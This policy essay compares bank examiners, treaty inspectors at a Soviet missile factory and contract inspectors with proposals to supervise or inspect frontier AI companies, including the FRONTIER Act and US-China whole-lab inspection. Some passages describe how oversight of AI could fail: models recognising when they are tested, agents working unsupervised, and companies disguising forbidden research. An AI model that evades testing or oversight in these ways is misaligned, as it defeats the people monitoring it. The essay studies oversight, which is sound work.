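Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York described how examiners work in *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach and colleagues, 2015). Examiners spend most of their time reading reports that the bank they supervise sends them daily, weekly, monthly or quarterly. They regularly meet people at every level of the bank, from directors to specialists, and may ask how a manager became comfortable with a particular decision. They mainly check whether the bank manages its risks well, and look at the underlying data when an answer seems inadequate or misleading. They also grade the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on matters such as its capital,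 loans and management.

When examiners find a problem, they can increase the pressure in steps.

| Step | Effect on the bank | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention | Managers must correct a stated problem, usually by a deadline | No |
| Lower rating | Can block mergers and new lines of business | No |
| Memorandum of understanding | The board signs a list of corrections | Usually not |
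| Cease-and-desist order | The bank has a legal duty to stop or correct a practice | Usually |
| Fines or removal of managers | Penalties for the bank or for individuals | Usually |
| Loss of charter or deposit insurance | The bank can no longer operate normally | Yes |

Supervisors normally keep everything short of a formal order secret, and a bank may not even publish its own rating. Secrecy makes bank staff more willing to talk and avoids frightening depositors, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge the examiners. Much of what the public knows about lenient supervision comes from an internal review, one examiner's secret recordings and the inquiry into a failed bank.

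### Evidence that examiners make banks safer

Banks in trouble attract more examiners, so a simple comparison of banks would make close supervision look harmful. To avoid this problem, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) compared banks by their size rank within the Federal Reserve's 12 districts in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*. Using records of examiners' working hours, they found that the largest banks in each district received extra attention, even after allowing for their size, complexity and risk. A bank that ranks fourth in a district of small banks might rank fifteenth in New York, so they could match the five largest banks in each district with similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts.

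The banks with more supervision held less risky loans, had steadier results and suffered less in downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. This is good evidence for extra examiner time, but the study cannot measure the effect of having examiners at all, because every large US bank has them.

A relocation in 1983 came closer to that test. The regional office that supervised savings and loan associations (lenders that mainly financed homes) in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff left. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) found that lenders in the region took more risks than similar lenders elsewhere while supervision was reduced. This result points in the same direction, though Texas also went through an oil boom and bust in those years, which may explain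 some of the difference.

How strict an examiner is also depends on who employs them. At many state-chartered banks, federal and state examiners take turns on a fixed schedule, much as FAA and Boeing inspectors alternated weeks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used these rotations to compare how the two treated the same banks. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. The paper found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. Concern for the local economy, and to some extent fewer resources, explained the gap better.

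### Problems that examiners noticed but did not get fixed

After the financial crisis, the president of the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how it had supervised the banks. Beim's internal 2009 report described a culture in which examiners deferred to the banks, waited to learn what their superiors thought and softened their conclusions until everyone could agree. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

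The New York Fed hired more specialists after the report, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer whom it assigned to Goldman Sachs in 2011. She concluded that Goldman had no proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors pressed her to change that conclusion, and the New York Fed fired her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* released extracts in 2014. In one extract, examiners discuss a Goldman transaction that their senior colleague considered legal but shady, and one of them worries that pressing the point would discourage Goldman from disclosing such things in future. The New York Fed denied that it had fired Segarra for her findings, Goldman said it did have a policy, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds. The recordings come from one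 team at one bank, but they show that examiners with unlimited legal access may still hesitate to use it because they depend on people inside the bank to tell them where to look.

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, is a clearer case because nobody disputes that the examiners had found problems. The bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew about $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review published that April. The review reported that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. In three successive annual examinations, examiners had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest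 rate risk, but they did not issue a formal finding on them until November 2022. They also began preparing a memorandum of understanding in 2022 but had not finished it when the bank failed.

Barr blamed the bank's managers first, but he also concluded that supervisors had been slow to recognize how vulnerable the bank was and slow to make it act once they did. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before drawing conclusions. Unlike the warning signs at Davis-Besse, which did not get past the regional office, the findings at Silicon Valley Bank reached its managers, but nothing forced them to act quickly.

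Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr in 2025, drew a different lesson from the failure. Bowman thought examiners had spent too much effort on procedures and paperwork and too little on the obvious financial danger. That autumn the Federal Reserve told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks, and Bowman announced a plan to cut the staff of its supervision division in Washington by about 30% by the end of 2026. The OCC and the FDIC proposed a similar limit on what examiners may raise as a matter requiring attention. In January 2026 the OCC dropped its fixed examination requirements for small banks.

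The record of thirty-one findings fits both explanations. The bank may have ignored its supervisors, or the supervisors may have buried the important warning among minor ones. Issuing fewer findings would help only if examiners escalate the remaining ones faster, and they will have fewer colleagues to help.

### Supervising an AI company

Wills makes the fullest argument for applying this model to AI in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. Wills argues that fixed rules would soon be out of date because nobody knows yet which risks will prove serious. Supervisors would instead have wide powers to gather information and discretion over what to do with it. They would begin with regular reports from each developer on its activities, safety measures and test results. They could then ask for more information, observe internal meetings and interview employees at any level. At first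 they might only pass good safety practices from one company to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes or withdraw a licence. They would also learn about unannounced models that a company was using internally.

Supervisors of this kind oversee a company, whereas many AI laws apply to models above a certain size. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain why model size is a poor trigger for regulation. A vetoed California bill would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many of the largest ones at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below that threshold. Developers can also dispute what counts as training, such as whether to include failed runs or the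 computing power used to generate training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research or computing. That would suit an embedded observer well, since they could follow decisions that affect several models at once.

Supervisors can monitor a company continuously without being based in its offices. UK bank supervisors mostly work from their own premises, while the OCC stations people in large banks. Nuclear inspectors need to see pumps and pipes in person, but most of the evidence at an AI company consists of logs, code, test results and messages, which a supervisor could read elsewhere. The main exception is a model's parameters, which supervisors would probably have to examine directly on site because sending copies elsewhere would create more opportunities for theft.

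The right to choose which records to open probably matters more than the right to work in the company's offices. Boeing's production workers mentioned the opening of the door plug in a messaging tool that no inspector was checking, and a supervisor with access only to the official records would have missed it too. But a remote supervisor can more easily end up reading only what the company has selected and summarised. Even a team of 20 could not read everything a large developer produces, and would have to rely on the company's summaries for much of it. Supervisors who work in the same building as the developer's staff can overhear that an experiment went wrong and ask for the original log.

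In September 2026, Leicht proposed placing independent evaluators permanently inside AI companies. They would sit in the cafeteria, join the internal chat, look through logs and ask executives for meetings. They would also investigate accidents and be able to contact the government directly. Leicht compares having the state place its own people in AI companies to the way the Chinese Communist Party puts its people into companies, and hopes that a layer of independent specialists would avoid this.

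### Expertise, pay and capture

An AI supervisor would compete for staff with some of the highest-paying employers in the world. Wills accepts that governments are often unwilling to match private salaries, but suggests that public service and real decision-making power would still attract some good people. Congress lets bank regulators pay more than the ordinary civil service, and the OCC covers its costs with fees from the banks. A similar fee on AI companies could fund a well-paid agency, which could be small because only a handful of US companies train the most capable models. But the pay gap between supervisors and leading AI researchers would probably still be much wider than in banking.

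Leicht's evaluators already have much of the expertise, but there are few of them. Leicht considers METR the closest to being able to do the whole job. Apollo Research, another testing group, does a slightly narrower range of work but is catching up, and the other groups are far from ready. Representative Josh Gottheimer thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Leicht concedes that the government would need some expertise in any case, to oversee the evaluators.

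Leicht expects evaluators to become tougher once the government requires companies to admit them. This would remove one incentive to be gentle, but the banking evidence suggests that capture would remain a problem. Banks cannot refuse their examiners, yet Beim found deference to the banks throughout the New York Fed.

Regulators try to prevent capture in several ways. The OCC moves the heads of its large-bank teams to another bank after about five years. For a year after senior examiners leave their agency, federal law bars them from taking a job at a bank they oversaw. Agencies also examine one subject at several banks at once, ask outsiders to review a team's conclusions, or appoint someone to argue against the consensus.

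Rotation and waiting periods are probably the weakest of these. If capture can set in within three weeks, rotating examiners after five years is too late to prevent it, and a ban on future jobs does little to influence an examiner who wants to get along with colleagues. Comparison between companies looks more promising. Alternating federal and state examiners exposed leniency that neither group would have noticed on its own, and 31 findings at Silicon Valley Bank stand out only when compared with the numbers at similar banks. In AI, one team could examine how every large developer checks its reinforcement learning graders. An evaluator placed at only one company, under a confidentiality agreement, could not make that comparison.

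### Political misuse

Wide discretion and secret findings could also let officials punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety. Wills lists arbitrary or biased decisions among the main drawbacks of supervision. The National Rifle Association, which campaigns for gun rights, made a similar complaint about New York's financial regulator, alleging that it had pressed insurers to cut ties with the group and hinted at leniency over unrelated violations in return. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, amounted to a violation of free speech. Similar fears led federal bank regulators in 2025 to tell examiners to stop considering "reputation risk", a category so vague that banks could read it as an instruction to drop unpopular customers.

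An AI supervisor could do comparable damage by delaying one company's model while a rival with better political connections released its own. Written reasons, deadlines and a right of appeal would make this harder. Leicht's evaluators could not delay anything themselves, so a biased evaluator could do less damage. But Leicht would accept a stopgap in which companies admit evaluators at the White House's request. This has fewer safeguards against political misuse than bank supervision, because no statute limits what the White House may ask for. Leicht calls the arrangement objectionable and would replace the informal requests with written agreements and contracts, perhaps through an industry body that sets standards, and finally with a law.

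### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) could become that law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the House in July 2026. It contains no clause that lets government officials enter an AI company's premises, and relies on private organisations that the companies hire.

The bill's duties increase with the size of the company. A developer counts as "large" if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and, over three years, has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its published safety plan. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company, and the fee may not depend on the result.

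The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Such a company must also retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The auditor checks whether the company follows its plan, while the verifier assesses whether the plan and the company's practices are good enough, including for models in internal use. The verifier reports at least every six months and sends each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company cannot edit it first.

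Auditors and verifiers both have a right to the records, staff and systems that they reasonably need, and a company that refuses faces a fine of up to $1 million a day. The bill mentions premises only among the security measures that a company may impose on its auditor, such as making the auditor read documents on site and restricting notes. It therefore gives nobody a right to be permanently on site, although a verifier with a duty of "ongoing monitoring" might well ask for this and could argue that it is necessary.

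If a verifier decides that a model poses an imminent risk of catastrophe, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the development, release or internal use of that model. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and a final one lasts 90 days and can be renewed. This route from observer to decision is much shorter than the one at Silicon Valley Bank, but it is available only in an emergency. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to push companies to fix weaknesses earlier. Bank examiners have intermediate steps for doing this. Under the bill, the verifier recommends corrections, the company replies within 14 days, and the verifier gives an opinion on the reply. The government can order another assessment but has no clear power to order the correction itself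 unless the danger is imminent.

The company also chooses and pays its verifier, as Boeing pays the employees who act for the FAA. The Commerce Department can revoke the licence of a verifier that loses its independence or approves models that turn out to be unsafe. That gives verifiers a reason to be strict, although they will also know that the company can hire a rival instead.

The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would preserve stronger state laws, which the July text would have overridden. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA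 Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill will expire if it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. A successor bill may therefore have better prospects in Congress, but it would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump dislikes anything that could hinder the industry and has encouraged it to police itself, and the accord he signed with company heads in September is voluntary.

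Some rival proposals would give the government a more direct role. Gottheimer's bill would make developers give the National Security Agency access to new models for 30 days before release, along with information about their training. The agency's officials would remain outside the company. Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan comes closest to bank supervision. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes charters that AI companies would need to operate, and federal safety inspectors who could order an emergency shutdown. Jayapal has published a framework but has not introduced a bill.

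### Whether the government could insist on entry

No federal statute provides for a resident inspector at an AI company. The nearest power may be the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defence that Congress must renew periodically. It has allowed the President to inspect records and premises when necessary to administer the act. An official might use it to get information about a particular training run, but installing a permanent safety inspector would require a very broad reading of the act. President Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI does not help either, since MeriTalk reports that its framework explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of models.

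Congress could pass a new law, but the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment limits on searches protect businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter a firm that refused them. This warrant is fairly easy to get, because the agency need only show that it chose the firm under a neutral plan. But the warrant authorises an inspection, and nobody has established that it could authorise an observer to stay for years.

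*New York v. Burger* (1987) makes an exception for closely regulated industries, which the government may inspect without a warrant if it has a substantial interest, needs to inspect without warning, and limits in law when, where and what its inspectors may search. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. AI development would be hard to add soon, because the Court has considered how long and how thoroughly the government has regulated an industry. *Patel* also suggests a simpler solution, since outside those industries the government can usually demand records without a warrant if the company can object to a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty.

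Wills's proposal has a stronger legal footing than a bare right of entry. Congress would prohibit training above a certain size unless the developer submitted to supervision, so access would be a condition of permission, as it is for a nuclear plant or a national bank. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that California took farms' property, and had to compensate them, when it required them to admit union organisers for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Court treated reasonable health and safety inspections differently, especially where access is a condition of a licence. A private evaluator with a permanent desk falls between the organiser and the inspector. The evaluator would have a stronger claim to be treated as an inspector if the law set out what the evaluator was there to check.

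Using private evaluators would not exempt the arrangement from the Fourth Amendment. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests by private railways because federal rules had encouraged the tests. Evaluators could likewise count as government agents if the White House asked a company to admit them. Their presence would be lawful if the company consented voluntarily, but a company that agreed under threat might later argue that its consent was not voluntary. Leicht doubts that any of the companies would sue, since OpenAI and Anthropic want to sell shares to the public and Meta and xAI value their relations with the administration. If none sues, this legally doubtful arrangement could last for years without a court ruling, and a company could end it as soon as it no longer feared the White House.

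## Foreign inspectors at a missile factory, and the proposal to send them into AI laboratories

A foreign government has no legal power to inspect an American company, so it would need a treaty to place observers in one. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, is a partial precedent. It banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. To help enforce the ban, American inspectors spent 13 years outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched a privately run rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah.

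In August 2026 two researchers proposed sending American and Chinese inspectors into each other's AI companies, and cited Cold War arms control as evidence that rivals can agree to inspections. The inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory had no right to enter it, but the AI inspectors would be able to read almost everything.

### What the inspectors could check

The Votkinsk factory had assembled the SS-20, one of the banned missiles, and still assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters and railcars. The Americans worried that the Soviets might put an SS-20 inside an SS-25 canister.

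Each country could station up to 30 inspectors, and the first teams arrived in July 1988. They could watch the exits day and night and patrol the fence. According to the Federation of American Scientists, most of the Americans soon came from a private contractor, Hughes Technical Services, and worked under a few military officers. They lived beside the factory on about 2.5 acres, had to request any trip a day in advance, and travelled under escort. Colonel George Connell, one of the first two site commanders, told a reporter that he was "paid to be skeptical". Unlike BP's well site leaders, the inspectors had no stake in the work going smoothly.

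The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, required large shipments to go through a single gate. The factory could have at most two other exits, each with sensors, and aircraft could land inside only in an emergency. The Soviets had to declare any shipment big and heavy enough to hold a banned missile, or its longest stage, before it reached the gate. The inspectors' options then depended on the vehicle.

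| Vehicle leaving the factory | What the inspectors could do |
|---|---|
| Too small or too light for a banned missile or its longest stage | Weigh and measure it, then let it go |
| Large enough, but declared to hold no large missile | Look inside; the Soviets had to show that any big container held nothing banned |
| Declared to hold a large missile | Weigh and measure the canister, take an image of its contents, and open a canister eight times a year |

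Inspectors could easily tell the missiles apart once they could look inside. An SS-20 had two stages and an SS-25 had three. The second stage was 2.87 metres long in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long in the SS-25.

Opening eight canisters a year was a fair deterrent by itself. If the factory shipped 80 missiles a year and ten of them were banned (both numbers are invented), eight random openings would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one banned missile. Imaging every canister would probably expose the first banned missile, and the US government did not consider its monitoring fully operational until it could do this.

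Inspection at Magna was simpler because the plant made nothing that looked like a banned missile. About 400 to 500 vehicles entered or left each week. For the first year, the Soviet inspectors checked by eye, and with a measuring tape and a fixed rod, for cargo larger than the first stage of an American Pershing II missile.

The protocol also protected the host. Each country could reject individual inspectors before they came and could examine their equipment to make sure it had no other use. An escort countersigned the measurements. The inspectors had to give the host a factual report every month, and the host could add written comments.

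### The dispute over X-rays

In February 1990 the Americans declared that CargoScan, their X-ray machine for railcars, was ready. Soviet officials objected to the storage of its magnetic tapes, its operating procedures and its radiation safety. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the officials also worried about what the X-rays might do to the missile's solid fuel and what design details the images might reveal.

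On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the factory. The inspectors measured it and asked to scan it, and the Soviets refused. Both sides agreed to park it in a building in the American compound, where it stayed for eight days while diplomats argued. On 9 March the Soviets said they would take it away without a scan. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked them to open the canister, and the inspectors used flashlights to look inside and saw three stages, as they would expect in an SS-25. Two more missiles left unscanned that day, over American objections.

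The inspectors could not stop a train, but they could quickly get the attention of senior officials. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and that experts from Washington and Moscow then spent five days at the factory. By the end of March the machine was scanning railcars under modified procedures.

Reciprocity probably helped, since a side that obstructed the other's inspectors for long could expect the same treatment of its own. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their inspectors at Magna, Utah, and the American commanders flew there to see it for themselves.

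### Why a gate was enough

The inspectors only had to check whether a banned missile was leaving the factory. The missile was too big to hide in an ordinary truck, and it had no military use until it left. The inspectors did not need to know how the Soviets built the SS-25, so the Soviets could keep most of their secrets behind the fence.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) offers a more general explanation. It classifies 24 weapons technologies by how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. If the uses look alike, inspectors need closer access. If the technology is widely used, closer access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement. The paper places five technologies with both problems in a "dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, and biotechnology and space technology in recent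 decades. Arms control has failed for nearly all of them, except for the treaty against biological weapons, which has serious verification problems.

Technologies can move between these categories. In 1964 military and civilian rockets looked much the same, so the United States wanted extensive inspections as part of a proposed freeze on missiles. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s military missiles sat in hardened silos and looked quite different from space rockets. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

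AI seems to fall in or near the dead zone on the same two tests. A cluster of chips can train a medical model one month and a tool for cyberattacks the next, and both armies and ordinary businesses use the results. The data centre itself is easier to monitor. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that a large training cluster is a physical installation that consumes power, needs cooling and depends on a concentrated supply chain.

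Even for missiles, inspectors at the gate covered only one factory, and the United States also used satellites and short-notice visits to other sites. According to International Information Programs, a US government information service, the United States carried out 851 inspections under the treaty, and the Soviet Union and its successors carried out 540. The right to inspect ended in May 2001, although the Arms Control Association noted that the Americans would stay at Votkinsk under START, a separate treaty on long-range weapons.

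The INF Treaty later broke down over the 9M729, a missile made by another manufacturer, Novator. The United States said the missile flew further than the treaty allowed, which Russia denied. In December 2018 Russia refused to let the Americans inspect it, according to Reuters' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (2018), and the United States left the treaty the following year. An inspector measuring missiles at Votkinsk could not have settled the dispute, because the 9M729 was made elsewhere and measuring its dimensions would not have established its range.

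### A comparison of 99 inspection arrangements

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026 it gathered about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students for two days to see what the data might suggest for AI. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari's *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* sorts 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance in treaties from 1959 to 2015 by who did the inspecting: the states themselves, a body that the treaty created, or an existing organisation.

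States inspected each other in 95% of the mechanisms in two-country treaties. In treaties among more countries, international bodies handled 47%. These bodies used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that transmit data continuously, at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspected each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give no comparable ratio for on-site visits. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues examined inspectors' access in the same 99 mechanisms. International inspectors more often had access to whole areas, while states inspecting each other concentrated on particular items, as the Americans did at Votkinsk. International bodies also carried out nine of the 13 challenge checks, which respond to a suspected violation.

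These figures show what governments have agreed to, but not which arrangements caught cheats. Only 21 of the 99 mechanisms used an international body, so classifying a few differently could change the ratio for remote monitoring a good deal. The subject of the treaty may also matter, since an agency that must account for nuclear material at hundreds of sites has more use for cameras than two countries counting missiles. The two teams also differ on whether the mechanisms come from 33 treaties or 31.

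Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new international organisation for an AI treaty. It would rely mainly on remote monitoring of power use, chip exports and cloud services, but would also send inspectors to investigate anomalies and make routine visits to the most important sites. Chennery and colleagues would begin with governments overseeing laboratories under two-country agreements and build an international inspectorate over the longer term.

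### Whole-lab inspection

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose to start with human inspectors, who they argue could already monitor an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. They work at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and published the proposal on the website AI Frontiers. It responds to a common objection from sceptics, who say that neither country would accept monitoring that exposed its secrets, and that technology for checking AI work without exposing them could not yet withstand tampering by a state.

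Under what Choussat and Khoja call whole-lab inspection, each country's inspectors would have physical access to the other's leading AI companies and data centres. The inspectors could read, but not change, the companies' messages, work logs, code and telemetry. They could also question employees and use AI systems to search the records. Choussat and Khoja say this would be simple to set up because companies already log their experiments, and most record their employees' screens and keystrokes.

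With this access, inspectors could enforce fairly detailed rules. They could examine the jobs that use the most computing power and check whether AI systems were designing better AI systems on their own. They could limit how long AI agents work without supervision and make sure that none started a training run. They could also test a model before and after post-training, and forbid training environments that made it much more capable. Training aimed at safety, or at narrow fields such as medicine, could continue.

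Choussat and Khoja think both governments might come to want this, because terrorism, mass unemployment and rogue AI systems would threaten them whichever country built the technology. They argue that little secrecy would be lost, because the secrets already leak. Researchers change jobs, publish their work and discuss breakthroughs in company-wide chat. Spies can bribe or coerce employees, and hackers can get in through the software or the hardware supply chain.

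The last part of the argument is about detecting hidden projects. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips, so governments could demand these companies' production and sales records and compare the total with the chips at declared sites. Satellite images and electricity data would provide a further check. If either country refused to admit inspectors, the other could restrict that country's chip supply or sabotage its training runs.

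### Judging the work instead of measuring the product

AI has no equivalent of the missile on a railcar. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. It can also leave over a network, or be dangerous without leaving, since companies use their models internally. *If you can't trust then verify* describes an early-stage design for a system that would let a rival check what leaves a data centre without exposing the secrets inside.

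Choussat and Khoja would have inspectors watch the work itself instead of a gate. One advantage is that inspectors could read informal messages like those about Boeing's door plug. But staff who knew that a rival state was reading their messages would probably write less down.

The inspectors would also have to make much harder judgements than telling 2.87 metres from 3.07. For example, training a model to find its own mistakes may make it safer, more capable or both. Tests before and after training would help, but models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and the two governments would have to agree on how much improvement to allow. A company that wanted to evade the rules could split forbidden research into small jobs or describe it as safety work. These difficulties are inferences, because nobody has tried whole-lab inspection, but the missed leak at Davis-Besse suggests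 that access alone is not enough.

To make such judgements, inspectors would need to know the work almost as well as the people doing it. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on leading AI models earn $500,000 to $3 million. Choussat and Khoja suggest that AI systems could do much of the reading, and mention using the company's own agents or trusted outside ones. However, the inspected company would control its own agents, and the two governments might struggle to find an outside system that both trusted.

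### Espionage as a price of access

An inspector who can see whether a rival is complying can usually see other things too. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) calls this a trade-off between transparency and security, and reports that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component. Both sides accepted the practice without publicizing it.

Disagreement over access has helped prevent agreements before. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Earthquake sensors could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspections would also have given each side a chance to spy. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty the two countries signed later that year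 did not ban underground tests.

At Votkinsk the negotiators limited what the inspectors could learn. Even so, the Soviets delayed an X-ray machine, partly because they feared it would show too much. Inspecting a whole AI lab would give a rival the code, the experimental results and the reasons behind them. It could also expose military projects, since some American AI companies work for the Pentagon.

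The claim that secrets leak anyway is only a partial answer. Choussat and Khoja describe plausible routes for theft but don't estimate how much each country already obtains. A spy may get one file, or an old one, and cannot easily ask an engineer to explain it, whereas an inspector would have continuous access to everything and a right to ask questions. The leading country would also lose more than it gained, making a deal harder to reach. Daley thinks a leading country that expected its advantage to be decisive would have no incentive to join even a weaker scheme in which each side only warned the other of large training runs.

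Choussat and Khoja suggest that a country refused access could respond by corrupting the other country's training data or attacking its chips. Inspections could also make such sabotage easier, a problem they do not discuss. An inspector who had spent a year reading a company's code and network records would know a great deal about how to do it. Each government would therefore have to consider how the inspectors' employer might use that knowledge if the agreement collapsed.

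Daley's remedy is monitoring that can confirm compliance without collecting much else, and that lets the inspected country check what the monitors have collected and kept. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether this can work for AI against a determined state. Such monitoring is also close to the technology that Choussat and Khoja hoped to do without. A compromise might give inspectors full access only to a few agreed activities, but they would then be less likely to notice forbidden work elsewhere in the company.

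### Sites that nobody declared

Choussat and Khoja rely on chip records to find undeclared data centres, and the method is sound in principle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors could also count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there.

A small error in the chip count can conceal a large training run. Suppose manufacturers' records show five million advanced chips in a country, and inspectors find 98% of them at declared sites. The missing 2% is 100,000 chips, more than enough for a large training run, which needs tens of thousands. Some of the missing chips will have broken down, and owners may have resold others or sent them abroad. Each government would also have to trust records from manufacturers under the other's control. The count would be most reliable for chips made after an agreement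 began, and much less reliable for those already in use.

A country could also split a run among several sites. Daley adds that better training methods may let developers reach a dangerous capability with less computing power, while staying within a limit that seemed safe when the two sides agreed on it. Smaller gaps in the chip count would then begin to matter.

If the records or satellite images pointed to a hidden site, inspectors would need access to it. *Article X*, part of a draft AI treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, would let an international agency inspect a suspected site if a majority of its executive council approved. The host country would have to grant access within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, which should make it fairly hard to remove thousands of chips. Staff could delete a model or its logs in that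 time, but inspectors could still find the undeclared chips.

Governments may hesitate to ask for such inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states have historically not requested them when a great power protected the suspected violator. Between the United States and China, the suspect would itself be a great power. The same researchers want anomalies in computing to trigger some inspections automatically.

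The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argues that Beijing favours AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat. Choussat and Khoja answer that their plan does not depend on trust, since each country would want to check on the other and could retaliate if refused. Retaliation might persuade a government to open a site that its rival had already found, but it would not help the rival find a hidden one. Inspectors at the declared companies might help with that, because they could notice that several senior researchers had left without explanation, or that somebody was copying large amounts of code to an unfamiliar address.

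## Observers at the data centre or the contractor's site

A customer needs only its contractor's agreement to send in observers, and can ask for it before signing the contract, whereas a government needs a treaty to send inspectors into another country's AI companies. US agencies have had the right to send inspectors to suppliers of goods for decades, and some of their staff work full time in suppliers' factories. No published contract for training an AI model, or for renting the machines to train one, seems to give a customer the same right.

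A customer who did win a place for an observer would have to decide where to station them, because developers often train their models in other companies' buildings. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent capacity from CoreWeave, which runs data centres for AI companies. CoreWeave said the multiyear deal would help Anthropic build and deploy its models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026). An observer in a building like CoreWeave's could watch the machines, but would have to be at the developer's office to read the code that runs on them.

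### Government staff in suppliers' factories

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the rulebook for most US government purchasing, and agencies copy its standard clauses into their contracts. For fixed-price goods, the inspection clause is *52.246-2 Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (1996). It lets the government inspect and test the goods, where practicable, "at all places and times, including the period of manufacture". The supplier must give inspectors reasonable facilities and help at no extra charge, and must require its subcontractors to do the same.

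The clause also allows for residents. The government can ask a supplier for up to two working days' notice of a test if a government representative is "in residence in the Contractor's plant", and up to seven otherwise. The Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees the Pentagon's suppliers, has staff in such posts. Kaneshiro (2025), in *My DCMA*, profiles one of them, Kyle Marsh, a quality specialist at a Connecticut factory that makes battery cells for the Navy, the Air Force and NASA. Marsh also visits other suppliers in the region, so he is only partly a resident.

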